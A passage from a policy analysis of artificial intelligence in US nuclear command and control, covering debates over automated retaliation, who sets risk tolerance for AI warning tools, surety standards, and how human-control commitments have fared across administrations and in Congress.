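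In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan objects more broadly to approving uses one at a time. He argues that no current model or simulation can capture the whole of NC3 in a real crisis, and that small failures in different places can compound. He therefore applies the precautionary principle, which treats uncertainty about a possible catastrophe as a reason to hold back. Long partly agrees, since he wants officials to assess each use for its effects on all five NC3 functions. Participants in the 2026 roundtable also wanted to test operators and software together, because AI models can be "spiky", performing very well on some tasks and unexpectedly badly on others.

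### Automation as an answer to short warning times

Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argue that shrinking warning times make more automation necessary. In articles for War on the Rocks, including one in March 2024, they called for an American "dead hand", a system that could order retaliation if an attack left leaders too little time to act. They expected comparisons with *Dr. Strangelove* and the *Terminator* films. Kritik Bakis' *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes their reply that the films' imagery "is quickly becoming reality".

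Proposals to automate retaliation address a real problem. An enemy that expected to destroy the American leadership before it could respond might be tempted to strike first, and a system that made retaliation certain would remove that temptation. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), an article by Schwartz and Horowitz based on their experiment in Britain, adds that automation may make a threat more credible, because a leader who has handed the decision to a machine cannot back down. According to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*, members of Parliament who read about an automated Russian threat were about 9% more likely to support abandoning the defence of Estonia. However, most participants did not change their position, and Schwartz and Horowitz warn that such a system could fail, misread information or be hacked.

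Shorter warning times also make automation more dangerous. In his paper for the 2025 workshop, Anthony Aguirre agreed that leaders may have less time to respond, and so doubted that they could independently verify an AI system's output. A machine that launched on a false alarm would remove the few minutes in which officers found the errors of 1979 and 1980.

The United States also has other ways to make retaliation more certain. Long notes that it has at various times delegated authority to commanders and arranged a clear line of civilian succession. Winnefeld has proposed a delayed order that a president could cancel. These measures have risks, but they leave the decision to launch with people. According to a summary of ChinaTalk's discussion with Vaddi and Chris McGuire, another former official, the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command, but Russia does.

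### Agreeing first on what is unacceptable

Wolfsthal suggests that experts begin with the uses that most or all informed observers consider unacceptable, or whose risks nobody can know, and look for ways to keep those out of nuclear operations. That way, they could make progress without settling these disputes or trying to set a risk tolerance for every component of NC3.

Judging AI function by function would save a great deal of work in a system with hundreds of components, and it would avoid the need for numbers that nobody has. People could also agree that AI should never launch a weapon even if they disagreed about deterrence. American, British, French and Chinese statements in favour of human control suggest that governments can agree on this too.

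But a ban that everyone accepts may prohibit only what few governments want to do. In New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, writes that it is unlikely that more states will automate launch, though he would not rule it out for North Korea. He thinks AI is much more likely to spread as an aid to national leaders. A War on the Rocks article similarly argues that preventing AI from taking independent control of nuclear weapons does little to reduce the real risk of unintended launches. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), a commentary for AI Frontiers, argues that fear of AI launching weapons distracts from more realistic threats.

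Wolfsthal's concerns extend beyond launch authority to software that infers an enemy's intentions and technology that could expose submarines. Agreement on these uses would be harder, because a government may object to a rival's use of AI and want the same capability itself. He finds it hard to imagine a president asking the US Navy to stop improving its ability to find Russian or Chinese submarines.

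The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes limits on AI that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed in September 2026. Sisson would let only humans start an AI-enabled cyberattack by the United States or China on the other's NC3. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide on nuclear use. He also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two governments cannot use the term to justify different degrees of automation.

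If officials have only a list of forbidden uses, they might come to treat any use not on it as approved, which would amount to standing acceptance of AI risk for most of NC3. To prevent this, they would need a second rule requiring review of uses outside the list.

The Firebreaks project is looking for rules to cover this middle ground. According to the Arms Control Association's *Firebreaks* page, the association is working with the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and the European Leadership Network, with funding from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, to produce a menu of specific options for AI safety and security in nuclear operations. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks* page calls existing recommendations "tentative and scattershot" and describes keeping a human in the loop as necessary but not enough to prevent every kind of accident AI could cause.

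"Firebreak" has several meanings in this debate. The project uses it for solutions in general. In the Federation of American Scientists' policy options, it means fresh approval when a tool moves to a more sensitive task. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* proposes automated firebreaks inside command systems to block AI-enabled actions that would lead to nuclear escalation. Such a block could work in seconds, faster than a review board could meet, but it would be more software that might fail or stop a legitimate order.

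The project's partners plan to have specialists in AI policy and nuclear operations draft the options, and then to assess them for the United States using tabletop exercises and other methods. The exercises will have many of the same limits as the earlier ones, though testing a specific rule against a specific crisis should reveal more than asking whether a whole function is risky. Experts on other nuclear-armed states will then consider whether the options would work there. A rule that relies on trusted commanders and a clear line of succession might suit the United States but fail in a state that lacks them.

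## Who sets the risk tolerance

If the United States adopts any rules that the Firebreaks project drafts, an official or committee will have to decide how strict they should be. People often speak of a risk tolerance for AI in NC3 as if it came from a single decision, but it takes at least three:

- how much risk of unintended use the country will bear in total
- how much a particular system may add to that risk
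- whether to put a system into service with the faults that remain after testing

Different people make these decisions, and each decision affects the others. Suppose tests show that an AI warning tool mistakes one in 200 launches of a certain space rocket for a missile, and there are ten such launches a year. The official who accepts this fault can expect about one false report every 20 years. If there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that leaders would respond to such a report by launching nuclear weapons, the fault adds about 1 in 2 million to the yearly risk of a mistaken nuclear launch. If a later president puts the forces on higher alert and that chance rises to 1 in 1,000, the same fault adds 1 in 20,000, although nobody has changed the software or reviewed the official's decision.

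### The total risk

The president has the most influence over the total. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013) names the president as the sole authority for using American nuclear weapons, and Hays describes the president's position in the same terms. Presidents also decide whether to keep the option of launching on warning. Under them, the secretary of defense runs the department that operates the forces. (The department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title since September 2025.)

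Congress affects the total risk through the size and makeup of the arsenal. Every year since fiscal 2017, its defence acts have required the Air Force to deploy at least 400 land-based missiles. The act of December 2025 put that minimum into permanent law, which stands unless a later Congress changes it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *What's New for Nukes in the New NDAA?* These silo-based missiles are the main reason a president might feel pressed to launch on warning, so Congress has fixed part of the baseline risk. The Federation attributes the rule to some members' fear of any cut in the missile force, so Congress does not seem to have been thinking about false alarms.

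The same act now requires the Nuclear Weapons Council to develop options for adjusting the country's deterrence posture as international conditions change, according to Liang (2026) in *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*. The council consists of five senior Pentagon officials and the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy that makes and maintains warheads.

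None of these powers requires anyone to state how much risk of unintended use they are accepting. A president may receive a secret estimate of that risk, but Strategic Command's regular assessment of the risk that deterrence will fail leaves out accidental launch.

### The risk that one system may add

Two committees could claim the right to decide how much risk a new system may add. One is the Nuclear Weapons Council. The other has the cumbersome name of Council on Oversight of the National Leadership Command, Control, and Communications System. Congress created this oversight council in December 2013. Their members overlap:

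| Official | Oversight council | Nuclear Weapons Council |
|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment | Co-chair | Chair |
| Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Co-chair | Member |
| Under Secretary of Defense for Policy | Member | Member |
| Commander of Strategic Command | Member | Member |
| Director of the National Security Agency | Member | – |
| Pentagon Chief Information Officer | Member | – |
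| Director of the White House Military Office | Member | – |
| Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering | – | Member |
| Under Secretary of Energy for Nuclear Security | – | Member |

The oversight council has the better claim to set the risk tolerance for a warning tool. Section 171a of title 10 of the U.S. Code, as it stood after amendments in December 2022, makes the council responsible for overseeing NC3, including the systems that warn of and assess an attack. Its duties include overseeing performance assessments and finding and reducing vulnerabilities. The section does not mention AI or set a level of risk for the council to enforce. It also does not specify who prevails if the two co-chairs disagree, though the secretary of defense could presumably settle the matter.

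The under secretary who chairs one committee and co-chairs the other is the Pentagon's head of acquisition. The under secretary should know the programmes well but also has to answer for delays, and requiring another year of testing would add to them.

The commander of Strategic Command sits on both committees and, since 2018, has been responsible for the health and sustainment of the whole NC3 enterprise. Cortino and Murphy think this has only partly solved the problem of unclear and divided responsibilities. The Air Force, Navy and Space Force still develop the new aircraft, satellites and missiles, so the commander is responsible for a network that other organisations mostly buy.

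### Standards that say "prevent"

The Pentagon does have standing rules about nuclear danger. It uses the word "surety" for the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, and it has four surety standards. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 3150.02* (2024) says that they provide "positive measures" to prevent:

1. a nuclear explosion from a weapon that is in an accident or that a crew has jettisoned
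2. deliberate arming, launch or release, except under emergency war orders or at the direction of competent authority
3. inadvertent arming, launch or release, in normal conditions and in credible abnormal ones
4. unauthorised access or actions, physical or digital, that may lead to a loss

An older Department of Defense safety manual defines positive measures as including design features, procedures, physical security and coded controls that reduce the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or unauthorised act, but do not provide absolute assurance. The department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* similarly describes weapon safety as measures to "minimize the possibility" of a nuclear detonation. The department therefore accepts some risk even where its standards use the word "prevent", but apart from the numerical criteria for warheads, the standards do not specify how much.

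When the Pentagon revised its nuclear weapons surety standards in December 2024, an official said in *DOD Reissues Nuclear Weapons Systems Surety Program Standards* that they had not changed in substance since 1960. The same few sentences had applied to weapons with vacuum tubes and to weapons with microchips. Supporters of a standing limit could cite this as evidence that a permanent, technology-neutral rule is practical, but the standards may have lasted because they did not specify an acceptable level of risk, so nobody had to admit that a weapon exceeded it.

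The standards also have a gap where AI in warning systems is most dangerous. If a false alarm led a president to order an attack, the crews would be launching under emergency war orders, which the second standard expressly allows. The fourth standard might apply if a hacker had corrupted the warning software, but not if the software had erred without any tampering. The Pentagon may deal with this elsewhere. Its 2013 directive refers to a separate document on the safety and security of nuclear command and control, S-5210.81, and the "S" marks it as secret.

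The Department of Energy's standards for its own work on nuclear explosives come closer to a rule that could limit an AI tool. *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026) requires a positive measure to interrupt each credible scenario leading to an unintended detonation, and a second, independent measure in case the first fails. A similar rule for NC3 would require two independent ways of stopping every credible path from a false report to a launch. Software that merged the satellite and radar data before anyone saw them would probably fail that requirement, unless officers could also see the separate readings.

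Such a rule avoids the need for a number that nobody can measure, but it depends heavily on what counts as "credible". An analyst who leaves a scenario off the list has judged it too unlikely to matter, without saying how likely it would have to be to be included. Some failures of a learned model would be missing from the list because nobody had thought of them.

An earlier version of the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* instead set the objective of reducing the likelihood of certain consequences to "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this test, a risk that was acceptable last year stops being acceptable once someone finds a practicable way to reduce it, which is nearly the opposite of standing acceptance. But the test does not cap the risk, so a large risk could pass if no further safeguard were practicable.

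### A warning tool on its way to approval

Imagine that a contractor offers a machine learning model that would combine satellite and radar data and tell a duty officer how likely it is that a launch is part of an attack. Public rules would apply to it at several stages:

| Stage | Public rule | Does it cover the risk of a mistaken launch? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The oversight council is responsible for warning systems | Only if the council chooses to ask |
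| Development | The programme's entry in an NC3 database must include a risk register | Only if staff list it as a risk |
| AI assessment | Congress has ordered a department-wide framework for AI models | Unclear |
| Surety review | The four standards, if the tool counts as part of a nuclear weapon system | Tampering perhaps, honest errors no |
| Accepting remaining faults | An official signs for known hazards | Only if someone has identified the hazard |
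| Service | The oversight council checks the warning system every year | No |

The tool might miss some of these stages. The database covers acquisition programmes that have passed a formal starting decision. The oversight council must also report to Congress on changes to the warning system's architecture, but the deadline is 90 days before either of two early programme milestones. If the model were added through an update to software already in service, there might be no new programme and no milestone to trigger these requirements.

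Surety review is similarly limited. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons and Systems Surety* (2026) makes the Pentagon's standards binding on the Air Force and Space Force. Whether those standards covered the new model would depend on whether reviewers considered it part of a nuclear weapon system or a separate source of information. For weapons, the Department of Energy's *DOE O 452.6A* (2009), which a later order may have replaced, sets a clear route for disputes. Staff refer surety problems they cannot resolve to the NNSA's administrator, and from there the problems can go to the Nuclear Weapons Council and its safety committee. Section 171a provides no such route for an engineer who thinks a warning model is unsafe.

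The official who accepts the risk from the remaining faults would probably work from the Pentagon's general system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. This standard ranks each hazard by severity and probability, and the department's acquisition rules require more senior officials to accept the worst-ranked risks. A single death is enough to put a hazard in the highest severity category. A fault that could kill one mechanic might therefore get the same severity rating as one that could contribute to a nuclear war, although a sensible reviewer would treat them differently.

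Congress has recently encouraged more flexible acceptance of risk elsewhere in the nuclear enterprise. According to Liang, the December 2025 act tells a new NNSA programme for rapidly developing weapons to use "tailored risk-acceptance processes" and to aim for a first weapon within five years. The Federation of American Scientists puts the traditional time at 10 to 15 years. The act therefore combines a deadline with a tolerance for risk, although the phrase may refer more to technical or financial risk than to safety, and it does not apply to warning software.

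Once the tool was in service, the oversight council would have to determine every year whether the warning system had met the forces' requirements for availability, survivability and endurance. All three requirements belong to the "always" half of always/never. A model that met them could pass the annual review even if it doubled the number of false alarms.

Another rule in Section 171a has a similar effect. The Pentagon may not spend money on a change that reduces leaders' warning time of a missile attack unless the secretary notifies Congress and then waits a year. Suppose one version of the tool held back each alarm for 30 seconds to check for confirmation from a second sensor. That might prevent a mistaken launch, but it would arguably reduce warning time and so require the notice and the year's wait. A version that sounded the alarm 30 seconds earlier but was wrong ten times as often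 would require neither. Congress had good reason to protect warning time, because presidents have so little of it, but the section has no matching protection against more false alarms.

Until December 2022, section 171a required the secretary of defense to report any anomaly in NC3 to Congress within 14 days of learning of it. The definition covered any unplanned or abnormal event, whether a person or a system had caused it, so a false alarm from an AI model would have qualified. Congress then removed the rule from that section, though it may have moved the duty to another part of the law.

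### The search for agreed measures

In early 2025, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop knew of no agreed American metrics for assessing AI in NC3. Congress's December 2025 act is broader and, according to the Institute for Law & AI, requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, as well as guidelines for buying new ones. It also sets up an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to make policy on the risks of advanced AI.

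It is unclear whether the Pentagon has produced anything specific to NC3. A general framework could help by requiring a record of every model's tests and versions. But a score that is good enough for a logistics program may not be good enough for missile warning, where the acceptable error rate depends on how rare attacks are and on what officers do with an alarm. The law also treats AI and nuclear weapons separately. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) shows that most of the AI rules are in the title on cyberspace, while the changes to the Nuclear Weapons Council are in the next title.

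A draft fiscal 2027 bill from the House Armed Services Committee would require a report every four years on plans for the nuclear stockpile, delivery systems, and command and control. If enacted, it might bring NC3 into a regular review, but the report could describe plans for NC3 without assessing its risks.

The most detailed public proposal for NC3 is a Federation of American Scientists memo by a policy fellow, *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*. It would have five bodies write a common framework for AI in warhead maintenance and NC3: Strategic Command, the NNSA, the Pentagon's policy office, its nuclear deterrence office, and its research agency, DARPA. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply the framework.

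The framework would measure how often a model invents false information, using data close to what it would handle in service. Testers would watch operators use the model while tired, distracted or under pressure, which most of the published experiments have not done. They would also attack the model to see how it and its operators reacted. These tests would provide much of the information an official needs to estimate the added risk, but someone would still have to set a limit on how much to allow.

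The memo also proposes that DARPA and the digital office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, as full members or on a subcommittee. Full membership would require a change in the law, but the council can set up subcommittees itself. Congress set a precedent for a middle course in 2019, when it told four budget and cost officials to attend the council's meetings as advisers.

The Nuclear Weapons Council may be the wrong council for NC3. According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Weapons Council*, Congress gave it oversight of NC3 in January 2013 and took it away that December, in the same act that created the oversight council. The secretary of defense can add other Pentagon officers to the oversight council without new legislation, so adding an AI specialist there would be quicker and would place the specialist closer to the warning systems. A defender of the memo could reply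 that the Nuclear Weapons Council's authority is growing again. Since December 2025 the law has called it the "primary mechanism" for giving unity and direction to the two departments' work on nuclear deterrence, which could be read to include NC3.

A more serious objection is that Strategic Command would help to judge tools it wants. Hays quotes General Cotton telling a Senate committee in March 2025 that his command "will use" AI to speed up human decision-making, although Cotton also promised that AI would remain subordinate to human authority. Leaving the command out would make the tests worse, because it knows better than anyone how officers would use a warning tool. But a separate body could run or check the tests, as the GAO did after the false alarms of 1979 and 1980.

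More members could also make it harder to tell who is responsible. Five bodies would write the framework, two would apply it, and two councils could claim some authority to approve the result. If a tool failed, each could say that another had accepted the risk.

### What suppliers can refuse

An AI company can refuse to sell its model for certain uses, or restrict those uses in the contract. In February 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were in dispute over two uses, domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, neither of which is specifically nuclear. A restriction on autonomous weapons would presumably bar a model from launching missiles by itself, but it would not clearly cover the warning tool in the example, because an officer would read the tool's output and a president would make the decision.

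Restrictions like these limit what a system can be used for without setting a level of risk. They bind only one supplier, and the Pentagon can turn to another. If the replacement is less careful, a refusal could leave the country with a worse tool, though it may also force officials to publicly discuss a use they would otherwise have approved quietly.

Officials have good reasons to limit a supplier's say. Voters did not choose its executives, and a company that could switch off a warning model in a crisis would endanger the "always" requirement. But suppliers know things about their models that officials need to know before formally accepting the models' faults, such as the data used to develop them and the tests they failed. Some of Maven's users disagreed with its supplier, Palantir, about who should catch outdated data. A contract that required suppliers to disclose known faults and stated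 who was responsible for each check would do more for nuclear safety than a general ban on misuse.

### Risk without a vote

Allies have the most direct interest among those outside the American government. Hays points out that reliable NC3 helps to assure Japan, South Korea and NATO members that the United States can defend them. They would suffer if a cautious system failed to respond to a real attack or a hasty one started a war. American warning radars stand in Britain and Greenland, so an AI tool could merge readings from allied territory into an alarm even if no allied government had helped approve the tool. Canada is in a better position because NORAD is a joint command, but no Canadian sits on either of the American councils. Host governments can still raise their concerns in private, and may have more influence than the law gives them.

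Rival states would be the targets of a mistaken launch, but they have no say in American approvals, and no government would give an adversary a veto over its warning software. Saltini and Pan's proposal would give China a limited voice, since China and the United States would agree on the goal and the numerical limits while each kept control of its own systems. States outside both the negotiations and the alliances would have no comparable voice. Brazil, for example, has no promise of American nuclear protection, but a large nuclear war could wreck its trade and perhaps its harvests.

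The American public has a voice through elections and Congress, but it learns very little about this subject. The U.S. Code requires the Nuclear Weapons Council to update the congressional defence committees on its decisions twice a year. The oversight council had to report every year until January 2021, but can now choose whether to report. Even when Congress demands detail, it tends to ask about cost and delay. Section 171a requires the oversight council's co-chairs to tell the same committees which NC3 programmes are more than 180 days late, but not to estimate how likely any of them is to contribute to a mistaken launch.

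Secrecy only partly explains why officials have not said how much risk they will tolerate. Evidence of a warning model's weaknesses has to stay classified because an enemy could exploit it, but a statement of risk tolerance would reveal much less. Reactor regulators debated their safety goals in public, and the Pentagon could do the same for NC3 while cleared inspectors checked the classified evidence. Officials would then have to defend a figure above zero to allies and voters, which may be a stronger reason for their silence than anything an enemy could learn from the figure.

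## Whether commitments have outlasted changes of administration

American officials have not said publicly how much risk of unintended use they will tolerate, but they have promised several times that people will keep control of nuclear weapons. These promises matter to the case for standing acceptance because that case applies no matter who governs. If administrations of both parties had kept the same commitments on AI, supporters could argue that the country's tolerance for the risk no longer depends on elections. The promises began in 2022 and have been tested by only one change of administration, from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in January 2025.

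### The promises and their status

In a 2022 joint paper to the United Nations, France, Britain and the United States pledged "human control and involvement" for all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the pledge does not mention AI. That October, the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human in the loop for the same kinds of action, covering decisions to end nuclear use as well as to begin it.

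Biden's later commitments dealt with AI directly. On 24 October 2024 his administration issued a framework of prohibited and high-risk uses, alongside a national security memorandum on AI known as NSM-25. According to Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024), the framework barred agencies from removing a human from the loop for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November, Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December, Congress included a policy on the subject in its defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text under the title *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*.

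Trump replaced NSM-25 with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) on 5 June 2026. Five days later, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence act that would ban AI from launch decisions (Liang, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

| Instrument | Scope | Legal force | Who can revoke it | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
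| French, British and American statement, 2022 | Human control of actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions | Political promise | Each government, for itself | Not publicly withdrawn |
| Nuclear Posture Review, October 2022 | Human in the loop for the same actions, including ending nuclear use | Executive policy | President or secretary of defense | Standing unclear |
| Political Declaration on military AI, 2023 | Military AI in general; no nuclear clause in the final text | Political promise | Each endorsing government | Not known to have been rescinded |
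| NSM-25 and its framework, October 2024 | Ban on removing the human from those actions | Binding on agencies | President | Rescinded June 2026 |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Human control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Political promise | Either government | Not publicly withdrawn |
| Section 1638, December 2024 | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders | Statutory policy with no penalty | Congress, by a new law | In force |
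| Defence act for fiscal 2026, December 2025 | Pentagon AI in general | Statute | Congress, by a new law | In force |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | AI in national security; no public mention of nuclear weapons | Binding on agencies | President | In force |
| Senate draft for fiscal 2027, June 2026 | Ban on AI for any decision to initiate a nuclear launch or detonation | None unless enacted | – | Not yet passed by the Senate |

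"Not publicly withdrawn" is weaker than it may sound. A government can leave an old promise on the record without intending to follow it.

### What the wordings cover

The most important difference between these texts is whether they cover the information that reaches a president or only the decision and what follows. A rule about actions critical to "informing" a decision applies to early warning, so it would prohibit a system that sent an alarm straight to the president without anyone checking it. It would still allow an officer to pass on an AI's conclusion after a cursory look, since that officer would be in the loop.

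The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not warning, planning or advice. Mennesson and Harjani (2025) also emphasise this limit in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability*. A president who ordered a nuclear attack because of a false report from an AI would still be exercising the human control that the statement affirms.

Section 1638 takes a different approach. It declares that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards", and names three ways in which it might do so:

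- through the functionality of weapons systems
- through the validation of communications from command authorities
- by weakening the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human actions

The second item in section 1638 covers a risk that the Biden–Xi statement does not address. A missile crew that receives an Emergency Action Message must establish that it is genuine. An AI tool for checking messages could accept a forgery, and the crew might then launch without any leader having decided to. The third item applies after the president has decided. Nextgov's *FY2025 NDAA angles to enhance DOD’s AI and quantum sciences capabilities* (2024) links section 1638 to the understanding between Biden and Xi, but the two texts overlap less than this suggests.

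Four possible uses of AI show the differences. The entries below follow the plain words, and government lawyers may read them differently.

| Use of AI | "Informing and executing" (2022 texts and the 2024 framework) | Biden–Xi statement | Section 1638 | Senate draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launches weapons by itself | Prohibited | Prohibited | Contrary to policy | Prohibited |
| Sends the president an alarm that nobody has checked | Prohibited | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed |
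| Recommends a strike, after officers have reviewed the advice | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Decides alone whether a launch order is genuine | Prohibited | Probably allowed | Contrary to policy if it weakens the check | Unclear |

Every wording rules out the first use but not reviewed advice, although many of the experts at the Washington exercises thought advice to a president was especially risky.

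Section 1638 does mention early warning, but in a separate passage expressing the opinion of Congress that the "considered use" of AI could strengthen the security of strategic communications and early-warning networks, make planning more efficient and improve the modelling of warheads. Encode, a campaign group that helped to develop the provision, accordingly says in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the policy allows AI in early warning, and calls it the country's first policy on AI in NC3. The policy was the first in statute, but the October framework had already prohibited one use of AI in NC3.

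The same passage calls for "particular care" to ensure that AI does not increase the risk that the country's most critical strategic assets "can be compromised". This resembles the standard of zero added risk but is narrower. The word "compromised" covers a warning network taken over by hackers, but arguably not one that misreads a harmless rocket because of poor training data.

The broader "informing" wording began to disappear before Trump returned to office. The State Department's first draft of its Political Declaration on military AI recommended human control over actions critical to informing and executing nuclear decisions. According to Shanahan, the Biden administration's final version does not mention nuclear weapons or their command systems. Neither the statement with Xi nor section 1638 restored the word "informing".

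### What the second Trump administration changed

Trump ordered officials in January 2025 to end Biden's measures regulating advanced AI (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*). NSM-25 nevertheless remained formally in place for another 16 months, until NSPM-11 rescinded it "and associated guidance". The nuclear prohibition was in the framework, not in the memorandum itself, but Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* describes the framework as a subsidiary document that the memorandum called for, so the prohibition was almost certainly rescinded too.

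The rescission also ended rules that might have applied to warning tools. AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) records that the framework set minimum standards for assessing the risk of "high-impact" uses and required agencies to monitor them. NSPM-11 ordered officials to write a replacement policy within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and standard test methods within 120 days.

There is no public sign that Trump objected to the nuclear clause. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says NSM-25 burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and made the government dependent on single vendors. The nuclear clause may have been dropped only because the rest of the document was. NSPM-11 also called for a classified annex on sensitive national security issues, and officials could have restored the prohibition there. Outsiders cannot check whether they did, so the public commitment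 is weaker even if the secret rule has not changed.

NSPM-11 contains some protections that could matter for NC3. It requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, which it defines to include the ability to monitor and correct them. It also bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which partly addresses the problem of models changing after officials have tested them. Systems must also respect the "chain of command", defined as a succession of individuals. An AI that ordered a launch would fit badly into such a chain, although the clause isn't an explicit nuclear ban.

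Readers disagree about the direction of the change. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises the memorandum for speeding up adoption while giving agencies little guidance on protecting rights. Klare considers the policy more cautious than Trump's earlier ones because it requires rigorous testing. Both are partly right about NC3. NSPM-11 replaced a specific prohibition with general requirements, and it also directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay", which will create pressure to shorten any long programme of tests.

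Other documents from Trump's second term don't address the subject. Mennesson and Harjani wrote in October 2025 that Trump had decided to skip a Nuclear Posture Review, which every administration since 1994 had produced. They were unsure whether even the review from his first term still applied. Biden's 2022 review therefore has no direct successor, and it's uncertain whether anyone still follows its human-in-the-loop promise. They add that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 does not discuss NC3 either. They ask whether these omissions reflect inattention or deliberate ambiguity, but the documents don't show which.

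Strategic Command was more explicit: its commander, General Cotton, promised senators in March 2025 that AI would stay subordinate to human authority. This is some evidence, though not strong, that the military's position survived the change of president. Cotton had already held the post under Biden, and "subordinate" is a looser standard than requiring a human in the loop for every critical action.

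Trump also resumed talks with China. After his summit with Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). A year earlier, Mennesson and Harjani had thought new steps to build on the 2024 Biden–Xi statement were unlikely in the short term. The incident channel could help a government explain that a software fault, not an order, had caused an alarming event. But it doesn't limit what either side may automate, and agreeing to talk about AI doesn't reaffirm the 2024 statement.

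### What Congress has added

The defence act for fiscal 2026 became law on 18 December 2025 and left section 1638 in place. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act, many meant to speed up adoption. None of the nuclear provisions highlighted in the Federation of American Scientists' overview of the act concerns AI in command and control. One provision covers both AI and nuclear weapons, but it deals with AI research at the agency that maintains the warheads (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 3117*).

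The Senate draft for fiscal 2027 would go further than section 1638, which only declares what should not happen, by prohibiting the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The committee's Republican majority accepted language that largely follows a Democratic bill, according to Liang, so the prohibition has support from both parties.

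Proposals that go beyond launch get less support. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a bill on 2 June that would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons, but the committee did not adopt that part. For military attacks in general, its draft requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the text does not specify what that judgment would involve. The House committee's bill would instead make the Pentagon extend its directive on autonomous weapons to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would cover one of the functions that the nuclear pledges do not, though the Pentagon would write the rules itself.

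Both bills would also create records of AI failures. The Senate's version includes near misses, which analysts of nuclear risk most need to know about. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in the House bill to identify, analyse and fix AI problems across the Pentagon. If they included classified nuclear systems, such records could partly replace the duty to report NC3 anomalies that Congress removed from section 171a in 2022.

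None of this was law by mid-October 2026. The House passed its bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, but a motion to begin debate in the Senate had failed eight days earlier. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026), published on 15 October, still compared the House's bill with the Senate committee's draft.

The Pentagon's present policy on suppliers makes a firm ban more important. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. If companies may not set limits, the limits have to come from law or from the government's rules. Section 1638 declares a policy without prohibiting anything outright, so it probably would not make a nuclear use of AI unlawful. The Senate's clause would make using AI for launch decisions unlawful, but its use in planning and warning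 would remain lawful.

### China, Russia, Britain and France

China's clearest commitment is its 2024 statement with Biden, which has not been tested by a change of Chinese leader because Xi has been in power throughout. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses of AI. Mennesson and Harjani report that Chinese experts discuss how AI could improve missile targeting and awareness of an enemy's movements. The 2024 statement permits both uses. Mennesson and Harjani also note that power has become more concentrated around Xi, so it is uncertain how much influence remains with the scientists and engineers who used to argue for nuclear restraint.

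Britain and France made the broader promise of 2022 with the United States. Britain also promised human political control of its nuclear weapons in its defence AI strategy that year. Its governing party changed in July 2024, and the new government has not publicly withdrawn either promise, so the record covers a British change of government as well as the American one. France has had the same president since before it made the 2022 promise.

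Russia has made no formal pledge comparable to these. Its published nuclear doctrine gives the president the decision to use nuclear weapons, but that rule does not cover what a machine may do. If Perimetr is still on duty, the doctrine has coexisted for years with a partly automated launch system. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea are not parties to any of the nuclear statements in the first table.

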